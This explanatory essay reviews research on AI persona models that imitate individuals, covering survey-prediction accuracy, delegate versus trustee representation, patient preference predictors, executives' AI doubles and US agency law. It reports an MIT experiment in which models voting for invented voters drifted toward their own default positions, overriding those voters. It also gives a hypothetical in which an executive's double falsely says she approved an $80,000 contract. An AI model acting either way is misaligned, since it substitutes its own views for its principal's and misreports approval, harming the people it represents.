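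GPT-5.4 cut the average error in estimating this exaggeration from 44.8 points to 23.3, but the average correlation with individuals' answers rose only from 0.190 to 0.222. Llama's error fell from 80.4 to 69.4, and its correlation rose from 0.017 to 0.111. Qwen's error fell from 18.0 to 15.8, but its correlation also fell, from 0.195 to 0.187. The newer models were clearly better at predicting groups, but their gains for individuals were smaller and less reliable. Fuller descriptions of each person helped in some cases and hurt in others.

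Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found a similar pattern with other recent models on the Twin-2K-500 tasks. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of 16 human biases, more than any other model they tried, which may mean that models are becoming less hyper-rational. But overall accuracy stayed between 67.8% and 72.0%, about what Toubia and colleagues had reported, and most correlations across persons were below 0.30.

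Kinzinger and Hartmann's June 2026 study, one of two with more encouraging results, built persona models from a German household survey. The best accuracy was 78.8%, and the best correlation was 0.590, which accounts for about 35% of the variation between people. One model scored between 65% and 66% with no personal data, and almost 11 percentage points higher with the full record. The gain was largest on the questions this model had answered least accurately without personal data, where knowing the usual answer helps least.

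Park and colleagues also reran their study in 2026 with Claude Opus 5.5. Given both interviews and survey answers, the models matched 72.8% of people's answers. People matched 79.5% of their own answers when asked again, and always giving the most common answer matched 59.3%. In a check on 200 participants, each model's answers matched its own person's 73% of the time and those of a model with no personal information 64% of the time. The Columbia models had shown the opposite pattern, so better models with richer records seem able to overcome much of the individuation problem on survey questions. Three members of the team co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, after designing the study and collecting the data.

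The best results come from tests whose questions resemble the record, and that resemblance probably helps explain them. Only about 4% of Kinzinger and Hartmann's test questions concerned attitudes, values or personality. About two-thirds concerned migration, housing, work or income, and facts of this kind are good predictors of one another. In Park and colleagues' study, the interviews contained the answers to about one in ten survey questions and some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten more. In the Columbia team's new studies on new subjects, the personal record barely improved predictions.

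More data alone may not close that gap. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) argues that broader coverage of a person does not by itself produce a faithful model. It proposes a method that learns explicit rules for when a fact about someone should change a prediction, and in which direction. For Moreau, one such rule might be that her dislike of debt affects whether she leases machines but not which pump she buys.

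### Survey answers and decisions with consequences

Almost all of this evidence concerns answers to questionnaires. A respondent who says she would dismiss an underperforming manager doesn't have to face the manager afterwards, and nobody loses money if she is wrong about what she would do.

Park and colleagues included one test with real stakes, five economic games in which participants could earn money. In one game, a player decides how much of a sum to share with someone else, and in others the players choose whether to trust or cooperate. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models given interviews missed people's choices by an average of 0.28. Predicting the average choice for every player gave the same error. When people repeated the games, their choices differed from their original ones by an average of 0.21. The correlation between the models' choices and people's fell from 0.56 with demographic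 facts alone to between 0.45 and 0.50 with richer records.

These results come from the 2026 rerun with Claude Opus 5.5, so they aren't due to an old model. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may show the values people express but not how those values affect behaviour when money or reputation is involved. The models also tended to choose whatever would earn the most, and neither interviews nor surveys corrected this. Relatedly, Peng and colleagues found that their models did worse on questions where one answer was more socially acceptable than the others.

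Five games about sharing a few dollars can't settle how well a model would predict business decisions such as approving a factory. But they suggest that an executive shouldn't build a persona model mainly by explaining to it how she decides. Her past approvals and refusals, made when the firm's money was at stake, are likely to be a better guide. Park and colleagues likewise propose adding observed behaviour to what people say about themselves.

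### Judges, lawmakers and central bankers

Judges are convenient for testing predictions of real decisions because their votes are public and binding. *Justice blocks and predictability of US Supreme Court votes* (2012) examines whether an algorithm could replace a justice using only the other justices' votes and the court's voting record, with no information about the law or the case. It finds that the justices were significantly more predictable than ideally independent judges would be. The algorithm doesn't imitate a justice, because it has no account of how the justice reasons. It also can't work until the other justices have voted.

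*A Computational Analysis of Oral Argument in the Supreme Court* (2023) describes a separate model for each justice, based on patterns in the words spoken at hearings. The models correctly predicted 73% of the justices' votes between the 1998 and 2015 terms. The court reverses the lower court in about 60% of its cases, so modelling each justice was about 13 percentage points more accurate than always predicting a vote for the party bringing the appeal. Language models can now imitate named justices much more fluently, but *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* tests the questions these models ask at a hearing, not the votes they cast afterwards.

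Researchers have used language models to predict how individual members of the US Congress will vote. *Political Actor Agent* (2024) gives a model a profile of each member, including the member's party, constituency and past votes. To predict the vote on a bill, the system has simulated leaders vote first, then shows their votes to the other simulated members. *Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress* (Helm and Chen, 2025) instead gives each model the posts from one member's official Twitter account, then uses the text the model generates to predict the member's votes and estimate how likely the member is to break with the party.

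A model could score well on lawmakers' recorded votes by predicting the party's position, with little information about the individual member. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), which combines models of individual lawmakers into a model of their party, notes that these votes can reflect party discipline or the choice of what comes to a vote, rather than what a lawmaker believes. The votes on which a member breaks with the party are therefore a better test, just as Moreau's refusals are a better test than her approvals.

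Research on central bankers mostly predicts what a committee will do. In the United States, the 12 voting members of the Federal Open Market Committee set the main interest rate. *MiniFed* (Seok, Wen and colleagues, 2024), an early simulation of the committee, reportedly projected the rate accurately and produced simulated members that behaved like the real ones. *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) predicted the committee's decisions in 2023 and 2024 with 93.75% accuracy, which corresponds to 15 correct decisions out of 16.

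That is an impressive result for forecasting interest rates, but it shows little about how well the simulation predicts any one member's vote. If it wrongly predicts that one member will vote for a cut and another will vote against it, the errors cancel out and it can still predict the committee's decision correctly. *A Persona-based Rate Action Index* (2026) creates a persona for each member, but it too checks the results against the committee's decisions. *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs* (2025) uses general types, such as members who favour higher or lower rates, instead of named people.

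### How thin the evidence on executives is

The people most likely to commission a persona model with spending authority, such as executives, are among the least studied. Their decisions are usually confidential, so a researcher testing a model on them would need both their cooperation and access to records of their decisions.

The closest evidence comes from *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), which describes persona models of real chief financial officers. The models used public data and each officer's earlier answers to predict how that officer would answer a business survey. Their predictions remained useful after the researchers controlled for differences between firms and for the officer's most recent answer. This is a demanding test because a person's last answer is often a good guess at their next one. The models worked best when they had a history of the officer's answers.

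The paper acknowledges that a model built from public data and old surveys can't fully recover what a finance chief knows about pending orders, cost pressures inside the firm and changes of strategy that the board has discussed in private. An executive's own company could supply some of this information, so an internal model might do better than the researchers' models did. But the survey asked for the officers' views of business conditions. A model that predicts a finance chief's pessimism about next year may not predict whether she will close a plant.

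*Using Large Language Models to Construct Virtual Top Managers* (2026) describes virtual chief executives built from real leaders' communications. The researchers gave them moral dilemmas and found that their answers broadly followed known patterns in human moral reasoning, but with weaker emotional reactions. The weaker reactions may realistically reflect how top managers think, as the researchers believe, or they could come from the language model, since Peng and colleagues found that persona models of ordinary people also give flattened answers. Only the real executives' answers to the same dilemmas could show which explanation is right, and the study did not test the models against those executives' actual decisions.

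Neither study compared a model's predictions with an executive's actual approvals, appointments or acquisitions. A company that gives a persona model authority over such decisions today therefore relies on evidence from survey respondents, or on tests of its own that outsiders can't examine.

### Changes of mind and new situations

Park and colleagues compared their participants' consistency over two weeks with earlier figures for the General Social Survey, which re-interviews people every two years. People were more consistent over two weeks on 108 of the 131 questions the two studies shared. A model that matches someone well this month may match them less well in two years, even if the model doesn't change.

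Telling the model what has happened since is apparently not enough for it to predict how a particular person will respond. Zhang and Ma tested a similar approach on survey data that followed people through the COVID-19 pandemic. They gave the models the date, a description of the pandemic at that point, or news of particular events. The models usually recognised the date and the events, but their predictions hardly improved. The accuracy of DeepSeek V4-Flash, for example, stayed between 0.765 and 0.770 under all these conditions.

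Suppose Moreau has approved 40 orders from one supplier. In May, a faulty part from that supplier injures a worker, and she decides never to use the firm again. She tells two colleagues and mentions it in one email, so her persona model has records of 40 approvals and only one email recording her change of mind. If the builder tests the model on randomly chosen past orders, nearly all of them will date from before the accident, and the model will score well even if it still recommends the supplier. Testing it only on decisions made after the latest record it received would be more likely to catch the error.

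Predicting a person's decisions is harder in situations that are absent from the record. Peng and colleagues tested whether their models would show a default effect, the tendency to stick with whichever option is already selected. The models showed it strongly in a well-known experiment, which was probably described in the language model's training text, but not in a new experiment on the same effect. A persona model could similarly do well on a standard business dilemma because its training text contains many discussions of it, but fail on one that nobody has written about. *CFOs Meet LLMs* also warns that past patterns may not hold when economic conditions are new.

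Rare decisions also leave too few cases for a test. If a founder has considered only three acquisitions, predicting all three decisions correctly is very weak evidence that a model is accurate, because coin flips would also get all three right one time in eight.

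## Predicting a person's choice versus judging that person's interests

Tests of a persona model's fidelity use the person's own answer as the correct one. That makes sense if the model's job is to choose as the person would, but less so if its job is to look after the person, because people often choose things that are bad for them.

Political theorists distinguish between delegates, who choose what the person they represent would choose, and trustees, who choose what serves that person best. Edmund Burke gave one of the best-known defences of the trustee approach in 1774, when he told the electors of Bristol that a representative owes them his judgement and "betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion". In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) quote the speech and apply the distinction to AI. They observe that researchers have mostly tested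 AI representatives as delegates, by measuring how well they reproduce people's stated preferences.

A representative can also act on what the person would want if better informed. In AI this idea goes back at least to Eliezer Yudkowsky's "extrapolated volition" of 2004, which concerns the values people would hold if they knew more, reasoned better and had longer to think. Suppose Ines Moreau is about to order a pump, not knowing that the supplier went bankrupt this morning. Almost anyone acting for her would stop the order, and she would be grateful. Correcting her reasoning is riskier. She dislikes debt, so she buys machines that she could lease more cheaply. A representative might call that a mistake even though she might consider it prudent. As a representative treats more of her traits as mistakes, its choices reflect her less.

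### Why imitation is not enough for an office

A perfect imitation of a person can serve only as a delegate, making the choices that person would make even when they are against the person's interests. If a man with lung disease would buy cigarettes, a faithful model of him buys them too. A builder could add a separate estimate of what is good for him, but the model would then be designed to depart from his choices, and every departure would count as an error in a fidelity score.

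When a person's role carries duties to others, a model acting for her must also meet those duties. Moreau spends the firm's money, and the firm expects her to put its interests first. If she tends to favour a supplier run by an old friend, a faithful model will favour him just as often. The firm would probably not accept "she would have done the same" as an excuse, because it could complain about her conduct too. Directors and other fiduciaries owe their companies or beneficiaries a stricter loyalty of this kind.

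Moreau's duty to the firm matters most when her habits would lead her astray. She can notice that she has been generous to a friend and decide to stop, while a model built to match her record would continue the pattern until the record changes. This weakens the argument that if Moreau reliably weighs the firm's interests, a perfect copy would be as conscientious as she is, reach the same decisions, and leave the firm no worse off.

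A trustee-style model could in principle avoid this problem by aiming directly at the person's interests, but it would need a way to determine what those interests are.

### The MIT voting experiment

Fulay and colleagues at MIT tested what happens when a language model goes from predicting someone's vote to judging what is good for them. The researchers used GPT-4o to write biographies of 100 fictional American voters. Four models then voted on two sets of policies on these voters' behalf. One set covered contested issues such as abortion, immigration and the minimum wage. The other covered five subjects on which experts broadly agree, including vaccination, water fluoridation and the need to cut carbon emissions. The researchers also asked each model for its own position, with no voter in the prompt, and called this its default.

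In the delegate condition, the model read a biography and predicted how that person would vote. In the trustee condition, it scored how good a yes and a no would each be for the person, from 0 to 100, in the short term and in the long term. A formula combined the two scores for each option:

U = w × S + (1 − w) × L

Here S is the short-term score, L is the long-term score, and w is the weight on the short term, between 0 and 1. The vote is yes if U is higher for yes than for no.

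One invented voter, Maria, is a Republican who looks after her elderly parents. On universal healthcare, Claude scored "yes" at 55 for the short term and 70 for the long term, and "no" at 75 and 50. With a weight of 0.2 on the short term, "yes" gets 0.2 × 55 + 0.8 × 70 = 67 and "no" gets 0.2 × 75 + 0.8 × 50 = 55, so Maria's vote is "yes". With a weight of 0.5, both options get 62.5, and a tie counts as "no". When Claude simply predicted her vote, it also answered "no". Whoever sets the weight therefore decides how Maria votes, and the method has no step for consulting her about it.

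The researchers also ran a version with scores for six five-year periods, in which a discount reduced the value of later periods. They averaged the results of both versions. On contested issues, giving more weight to the long term moved the votes of all four models towards their own defaults:

| Model | Votes matching the model's default when it predicted the vote | Votes matching the default when it judged long-term interests |
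|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

Averaged across the four models, support for increasing immigration into the United States rose from 59% to 92%. More immigration was also the default position of all four. The change mostly affected voters who disagreed with the models' default positions. Among Republican profiles, the share of votes on contested issues that matched the default rose from 19% to nearly 62%, while among Democratic profiles it fell slightly, from 92% to 86%.

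On the subjects where experts agree, the same shift looks like an improvement. For example, support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. But the models' defaults matched the expert view on almost all of these subjects. The votes could have improved because the models reasoned well about each voter's interests, or because they drifted towards their own defaults. The results on contested issues suggest that drift explains at least part of the change.

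The scores also leave out much of what people vote about. Margaret, another invented voter, is a staunch Republican in poor health. GPT-4o scored a universal state pension at 85 and 90 for her, against 50 and 40 without it, citing her income and medical costs. It mentioned her belief in self-reliance only when predicting that she would vote no. A voter may know that the pension would benefit her and still oppose it on principle, in which case a representative who votes for it overrules her values.

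The voters were invented, so nobody could check the predicted votes or ask these people whether they would accept being overruled for their own good. Newer models have since replaced all four that the researchers used, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about current ones. But in each company's pair of models, the larger one moved further towards its default, so greater capability alone may not remove the problem.

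### Patients who can no longer decide

In medicine, someone often has to decide for a patient who cannot answer. Earp and colleagues describe a 26-year-old woman, S, whose heart stops at home. Doctors revive her, but six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on tube feeding. She left no advance directive, a document that sets out a person's treatment wishes in case they lose the ability to decide. Her husband and parents disagree strongly about what she would have wanted.

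Under the substituted-judgment standard, a surrogate, who decides on another person's behalf, should make the choice that person would have made. Under the best-interests standard, the surrogate should choose what best promotes the person's overall well-being. These standards correspond roughly to delegate-style and trustee-style representation. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, report that most US states direct doctors to a surrogate, usually a relative, and tell the surrogate to use substituted judgment.

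Relatives and other surrogates are not very good at predicting which treatments a patient would choose. Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 studies in which 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates considered hypothetical illnesses. The patients said which treatments they would want, and the surrogates separately guessed their answers, correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates did no better when the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment wishes with them, and several studies found that doctors were less accurate than surrogates.

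Even these percentages can overstate how well surrogates predict patients' choices. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* describes 200 patient-surrogate pairs who considered a drug for stroke. The surrogates predicted the patient's answer correctly in 96% of pairs, but they identified only one of the five patients who would have refused the drug. Guessing yes every time would have been more accurate, as it would have been with Moreau's purchase requests.

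Shalowitz and colleagues also tested a crude rule based on surveys of the American public. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise doesn't. On a set of easier scenarios, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%. If surrogates had authority because they predict best, a rule that uses no information about the patient's own values would have an equal claim to it. Their authority must rest on something else, such as the patient's choice of them, the law, or their relationship with the patient.

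Many surrogates see their task as judging what is good for the patient, not predicting what the patient would choose. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study of surrogates, mainly white, educated American women, in which 78% focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. In interviews with 26 experienced surrogates, *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* found that 21 supported the idea of software that predicts what patients want. The other five would not use it because they based decisions on the patient's best interests, which even a perfectly accurate prediction of the patient's wishes would not establish.

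That may be too quick, because what a patient wants is also evidence of what is good for them. Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026) therefore propose using AI predictions to improve best-interests decisions as well, in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*. A prediction that S would have hated depending on machines could then count in the decision without settling it.

### A predictor built for one patient

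Earp and colleagues propose a personalised patient preference predictor, a language model fine-tuned on one patient's emails, health records, questionnaire answers and similar material. It would predict which treatment the patient would want, how the patient would want others to make the decision, and how certain the patient would be. For S, it might predict that she would want tube feeding to continue even if most women of her age and background would refuse it.

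Nobody has yet shown that such a model works. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, an April 2026 reply to critics by the predictor's proposers, reported that they had not yet completed or formally tested a detailed prototype. The closest test is *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), which used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether someone would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart stopped. Its models were right up to 70.6% of the time and predicted participants' choices better than their partners did. But the models learned patterns across the whole group, so they were not persona models, even when they used richer information about a person's preferences.

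Cheng, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, came closer to imitating individuals by giving GPT-4 a sample of a person's choices between treatments. In one experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample choices to 64% with ten, then levelled off. In two others it was about 70%. Human surrogates aren't very accurate, and GPT-4 did roughly as well as they do.

Critics of the predictor doubt that accuracy is enough. Some argue that respecting a patient's autonomy means understanding and applying the patient's own reasons, which software cannot do. Earp and colleagues answer that we don't ask this of relatives. If a husband reports that his wife told him last month that she would refuse dialysis, doctors take the report seriously even if he never understood why. This answer is good but limited, because the husband is repeating what his wife said, while a model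 usually infers a wish that the patient never stated. People therefore have more reason to ask how the model reached its conclusion. *The Enduring Promise* suggests that a model could point to its evidence, such as an old email in which the patient said he would never want to live unable to communicate. A family could then read the email and judge for themselves.

A related worry is that the model will fall back on what most people in its training data would want and express it in the patient's own phrases. The proposers treat this as a technical problem, since builders can adjust how strongly the personal data influence the model. They may be right, but the drift in the MIT experiment is some evidence for the worry. Families will also find it hard to argue with a general opinion when it is expressed in a familiar voice.

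*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* poses a dilemma for the proposal. If S had written clearly about tube feeding, her family could read what she wrote, so a model would be unnecessary. If she never wrote anything relevant, a model of her would have little evidence to use. The proposers' best reply is that much of the evidence lies between these extremes. A person may leave thousands of messages that each reveal a little about how she regards dependence, pain and risk, and no relative could read and weigh them all. Only tests can show whether a model can make a reliable prediction from this evidence.

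Schwan, one of the critics, asked whether the model should predict the choice the patient would actually make or the choice that best fits the patient's values. The proposers agree that it should predict the choice that best fits the patient's values. They give the example of a patient with a morbid fear of needles who would have refused medicine through a drip. They think doctors should not withhold the medicine for that reason, because the refusal would come from fear rather than the patient's values.

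Most people would probably want doctors to treat them in that situation. But this answer abandons pure delegate-style representation. Someone then has to decide which refusals come from fear and which from conviction, and a doctor who doesn't share a patient's religion may get that wrong. The usual tests also no longer measure the right thing, because they compare a model's predictions with the choices people say they would make. A model that correctly predicts the refusal of the drip gets a point for an answer its designers would reject.

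The proposers want the predictor to support human surrogates, who would remain responsible for the decision. Critics reply that an exhausted family may feel obliged to follow a confident answer from a machine. Earp and colleagues acknowledge that risk and suggest showing how uncertain the model's answer is. They also want use of the model to be voluntary.

### Training a proxy for the end of life

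A patient who can still decide could check and correct a model of herself before anyone needs it. Sim, Foong and colleagues (2026), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, tried this in Singapore with 15 people aged 41 to 68. They studied advance care planning, in which people work out what treatment they would want near the end of life. Each participant listed the activities and goals that mattered to them and rated how much pain and expense they would accept to live longer. GPT-4o used this information to act as their proxy.

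The participants then went through five scenarios, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives who disagreed. In each, they first decided whether they would want CPR. After that, they saw the proxy's recommendation and reasons, said whether they agreed, and gave feedback for the next round.

The participants accepted 65 of the 75 recommendations, or 86.7%. In nine of those 65 cases, the proxy had recommended the opposite of what the person had just chosen, and the person changed their mind. The proxy matched people's first choices in only 56 of the 75 cases, about 75%. Recommending the most common answer in each scenario to everyone would have matched 53. That rule requires knowing the most common answers in advance, and a gap of three means little with so few people, but the comparison gives little evidence that the proxy had learned what made each person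 different.

One man, who had never heard of advance care planning before, accepted a recommendation that went against his own choice in three of the five scenarios. The proxy may have helped him think the question through, or he may have deferred to it. Kenny Choo, one of the researchers, warns in Asia Research News' *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves* against treating the 86.7% agreement rate as a measure of success, because high agreement can also come from acquiescence, people's tendency to trust automated advice, or an agreeable model. One participant complained that the proxy was too agreeable and should have challenged him more.

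The participants disagreed about how much power an AI proxy should have. One woman said she would trust it over her doctor, and thought it might be better than relatives who want a patient to live no matter what. A man who had accepted four of its five recommendations still said it could not make such a painful decision. Others wanted it to speak for them, with a human giving final approval. It could not currently bind anyone in Singapore, where doctors need not follow even a legally appointed human proxy on resuscitation and must consider the patient's best interests.

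One widow chose CPR in most of the scenarios although she knew it is "not very effective". She wanted her children to know that somebody had tried, so they would not feel guilty. A doctor looking only at her medical interests might well decide against CPR, while a faithful proxy would ask for it. A relative who knew her reasons could ask the children whether they still need the attempt, an option that neither standard quite describes.

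Training a proxy can also change the person it is supposed to copy. One participant said the proxy gave her words for what she was feeling, and Choo points out that a system that supplies the words also shapes them. If people gradually adopt the proxy's recommendations as their own wishes, its fidelity score will rise even if it has learned nothing more about them. Recording their choices before they see any recommendation, as Sim and colleagues did, at least makes that influence visible.

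## Approvals by an executive's AI double

Unlike a patient who trains a proxy to make decisions about her own life, an executive who approves a contract is spending a company's money. A persona model that approves contracts in her place therefore needs the company's permission as well as hers. Several well-known executives used AI doubles of themselves in 2025 and 2026. Press reports describe these doubles talking to investors, customers and staff, but not approving contracts.

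### What the doubles were allowed to do

*CEO of a $25.9 billion bank* (Burleigh, 2026) reports that on April 24, 2026, half an hour into a call about quarterly results, Customers Bank chief executive Sam Sidhu told analysts that an AI clone had delivered his prepared remarks. The clone made no decisions, but its listeners still cared who was speaking. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the bank's finance chief took care to say that his own presentation "was me the whole time", and one analyst admitted to still recovering from the shock.

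Sidhu called this a first for a public company's earnings call, but Sebastian Siemiatkowski of the payments company Klarna and Eric Yuan of Zoom had used avatars to present quarterly results in 2025. Those avatars also only spoke. Yuan would like to go further, and told The Verge in 2024 that he could send a digital version of himself to a meeting and go to the beach.

Klarna also opened a hotline in June 2025 on which anyone could talk to an AI Siemiatkowski. Eadicicco reports in *Want to get ahead?* that it took more than 3,000 calls, about topics such as payment options and refunds. When CNN called to ask whether Klarna would replace its staff with AI, the avatar answered that the company did not aim "to replace our human teams entirely". The real Siemiatkowski has predicted that AI will help shrink the workforce from 3,000 to fewer than 2,000 by 2030. Both statements can be true, but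 an employee who heard only the avatar's might overestimate her job security.

*Boss Created An AI Version Of Himself* (Mattes, 2026) describes a chatbot double of Klarna's marketing chief, David Sandström. The chatbot listens to employees' complaints about budget cuts, takes the blame on Sandström's behalf and compiles the complaints into feedback. Mattes does not describe it as having any power to restore a budget.

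Jeremy Allaire, who runs Circle, which issues a digital currency tied to the dollar, used Claude to build an AI double from his podcast interviews, public writing and internal messages. The Straits Times' *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026) reports that the double first helped him write drafts, and that he then opened it to more than 1,000 employees, who can consult it before they bring something to him. The double formally only advises, but an employee who gets a cool answer from it may drop the idea without Allaire ever hearing of it. In those cases the advice has the effect of a refusal, but there is no formal decision for anyone to review.

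Meta's AI double of Mark Zuckerberg was at an early stage when the Financial Times reported on it in April 2026. The Irish Times' *Meta builds AI version of Mark Zuckerberg to interact with staff* (2026), a reprint of that report, describes an animated character that could offer employees conversation and feedback. Meta was training it on his tone, public statements and recent thinking about strategy. Meta was also building him a separate "CEO agent". The Next Web's *Meta is building an AI version of Mark Zuckerberg* (2026) explains that the agent assists Zuckerberg by finding information for him, while the character would stand in for him.

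A few systems may already do more than advise. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot*, mention lightweight office assistants that handle approvals, although an assistant can apply a spending rule without imitating anyone. In their workshops, 13 managers and 10 workers imagined a future with "manager clones". Participants liked the idea of clones attending meetings, passing on information and doing routine work, but both groups worried about who would be accountable.

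Even some people who sell this kind of technology would not let it make decisions. In The National's *Can AI avatars ensure that a CEO has eyes and ears everywhere?* (July 2025), two executives of the AI company Quant expect doubles to attend meetings and report back, but hold that no avatar could truly decide a company's direction, staffing or choice of products. They offer little argument for this limit. Approving a replacement compressor is a much smaller decision than any of those, and a double would save the most waiting there.

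Ottino and Uzzi (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg is outsourcing his thinking to AI*, give a better reason for caution. They distinguish the friction of coordination, such as scheduling and approvals, from the friction between people who see a problem differently. They argue that AI can usefully reduce the first, but that leaders need the second. A single approval can involve both. When Ines Moreau telephoned the plant supervisor about the compressor, the call delayed the purchase but also gave him a chance to tell her something that was not in the file. A double that approves immediately removes both the delay and the conversation.

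### Can employees tell the double from the boss?

In the best-known experiment on executives' doubles, Choudhury (2024) and two other researchers built a bot that imitated Wade Foster, chief executive of the software company Zapier. Their method, which they named the Wade test, measures whether people can tell a machine from a particular person they know, rather than from humans in general, as the Turing test does.

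*How Would We Feel If The CEO ... Was Really A Bot?* describes how researchers trained a language model on Foster's emails, Slack messages and other communications. Foster and the model each answered ten real questions from a session in which new hires could ask him anything. The researchers then invited all 800 employees to work out which answers were Foster's. Of the 105 who took part, about 90% had been with the company for at least three years.

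The employees were right 59% of the time, where guessing would have given about 50%. They correctly identified 61% of Foster's answers and 57% of the bot's, so they took the bot for their boss in 43% of cases and took their boss for a bot in 39%. (The study's abstract gives 59% as the figure for the bot's answers.)

Employees rated an answer as less helpful when they believed that AI had written it, whether or not it had. In a second study by the same researchers, members of the public read chief executives' answers to earnings-call questions alongside AI imitations, with some of the labels switched. They too gave lower ratings to answers labelled as AI, even when the answers came from a chief executive.

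The study used only ten questions from new hires and volunteers from only 13% of the staff, so it can't support precise conclusions. It tested whether the bot sounded like Foster, not whether it would have approved the same budgets. Still, if long-serving employees often can't tell from the wording whether a message came from their chief executive, a plant manager can't rely on the wording to tell whether an approval came from an executive. The aversion to AI answers makes this worse by giving executives a reason not to label their doubles.

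### Actual and apparent authority

When somebody approves a contract in a company's name, agency law determines whether the contract binds the company. The standard summary of American agency law is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Courts often follow it, although it is not a statute.

An agent has actual authority to act if, when she acts, she reasonably believes that the principal wants her to, based on what the principal has said or done. Part of this authority is usually express, as when a letter allows Moreau to approve purchases up to a certain amount. The rest is implied. If she may buy a machine, she may normally also agree on a delivery date, though nobody has told her so.

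Apparent authority exists when an outsider reasonably believes that someone has authority to act for the principal, and that belief comes from the principal's own words or conduct. A company can create it by giving someone a title and letting her deal with suppliers. This rule protects suppliers, who can't read the company's internal rules and would otherwise have to check every order with the board.

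The requirement that the belief be traceable to the principal matters a great deal for persona models. If a stranger builds a double of Moreau from her conference talks and it orders a compressor in her voice, the supplier may be entirely convinced. But the firm did nothing to create that belief, so it ordinarily owes nothing. The answer could be different if the firm itself had connected the same double to Moreau's email account, because the firm's conduct, and not just the likeness, would then have contributed to the belief.

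Agency law also restricts sub-delegation, in which an agent passes her task to somebody else. Under the Restatement, an agent may appoint a subagent only if she has actual or apparent authority to do so, and she remains responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. Traditionally, agents could hand over mechanical tasks freely but needed the principal's agreement to hand over matters of judgement. Moreau can ask a clerk to send out an order she has approved, but she needs the firm's agreement to let the clerk decide what to approve, because the firm chose to rely on her judgement.

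### Why the law treats a double as a tool

A double can't be a subagent, because American law doesn't recognise a program as an agent. The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons, in which one agrees to act for the other and under the other's control. A person can be a human being, an organisation or another entity that can hold rights and owe obligations. A program can't consent to the role, owe its principal loyalty or pay damages. The Restatement's commentary therefore classes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". If a program malfunctions, even in a way nobody foresaw, its user faces the same consequences as if any other instrument had malfunctioned.

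The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model law that every state except New York has adopted, takes the same approach, though its term "electronic agent" is less helpful. The term means a program that acts or responds without a human reviewing each step, but the Act's official comments describe such a program as a tool. Section 14 allows two such programs to form a contract even if no individual was aware of what they did or reviewed the terms, and it also allows a program and an individual to form one. Another section attributes an electronic message to a person if it was that person's act, which according to the comments includes the acts of the person's electronic agent.

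Section 14 therefore prevents a company from escaping a contract merely because no human looked at it. But the section doesn't give the program any authority, and it leaves open whether the person using the program had authority to commit the company. If Moreau uses a double to answer suppliers, it can have no more power to bind the firm than she has.

Calling a persona model a tool is compatible with Lazar's argument that a system beyond anyone's effective control can itself hold power. Lazar describes who shapes the outcome, while the law determines who has to honour it. The less control Moreau has over her double, the more a supplier needs a rule that stops the firm from blaming the software.

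That rule can bind the user to something she would never have approved. The 1999 Act's drafters foresaw autonomous programs, and their comments leave courts some room to adapt. Ordinary contract law also gives some protection. If a double agrees to pay $8 million for an $80,000 machine, the supplier has good reason to suspect a mistake, so the firm can probably avoid the contract.

Under American law, the same rules would cover the compressor order that Moreau's firm sent in August without anyone's authority. The supplier received a normal order from the firm's own system, so the firm almost certainly has to pay. A binding contract therefore does not prove that the double held decision authority, because an approval can bind a company even when nobody had the right to give it.

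### One approval, step by step

Suppose Moreau's firm has a plant in Ohio, and Ohio law governs its purchases there. A supplier, Harlan, sends a written offer to sell the plant two compressors for $80,000. Moreau has connected her double to the staff chat and her email account, where it answers routine messages in her name, and the firm knows this. On Monday the plant manager, Paul Reyes, asks in the chat whether she has approved the offer. The double says she has, although Moreau has never seen the offer. On Tuesday Harlan's sales director emails Moreau with the same question, and the double replies, "The contract is approved. Please go ahead."

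Monday's answer stays inside the firm, so it creates no contract, but it may affect what Reyes is entitled to do. If the firm has told its managers to treat the double's approvals as Moreau's, and Reyes knows of no limit that the purchase would break, he can reasonably believe that the firm wants him to place the order, and he has actual authority to place it. If the firm has told them that the double only gives advice, he should check with Moreau first. If it has told them nothing, Reyes has to guess, and the Wade test suggests that the wording won't help him much.

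Tuesday's email is more serious, because it accepts an offer.

**With a written limit.** Suppose a letter from the board lets Moreau approve purchases up to $50,000. She had no actual authority to spend $80,000, so her double had none either. If Harlan knew about the limit, perhaps because the firm prints it on its purchasing terms, Harlan could not reasonably rely on the email, and the firm is not bound. If the limit appears only in an internal document, the firm is probably bound, because heads of operations commonly buy equipment at this price, the firm gave Moreau that post, and it allowed the double to write from her address. The firm can't hold Harlan to a limit it kept private, though it can take the matter up with Moreau.

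The result could have been different if every email from the double had carried a notice that it was automated and could not commit the company. Harlan would then have had good reason to wait for a human. Such a notice protects the firm better than a private spending limit because the supplier can see it.

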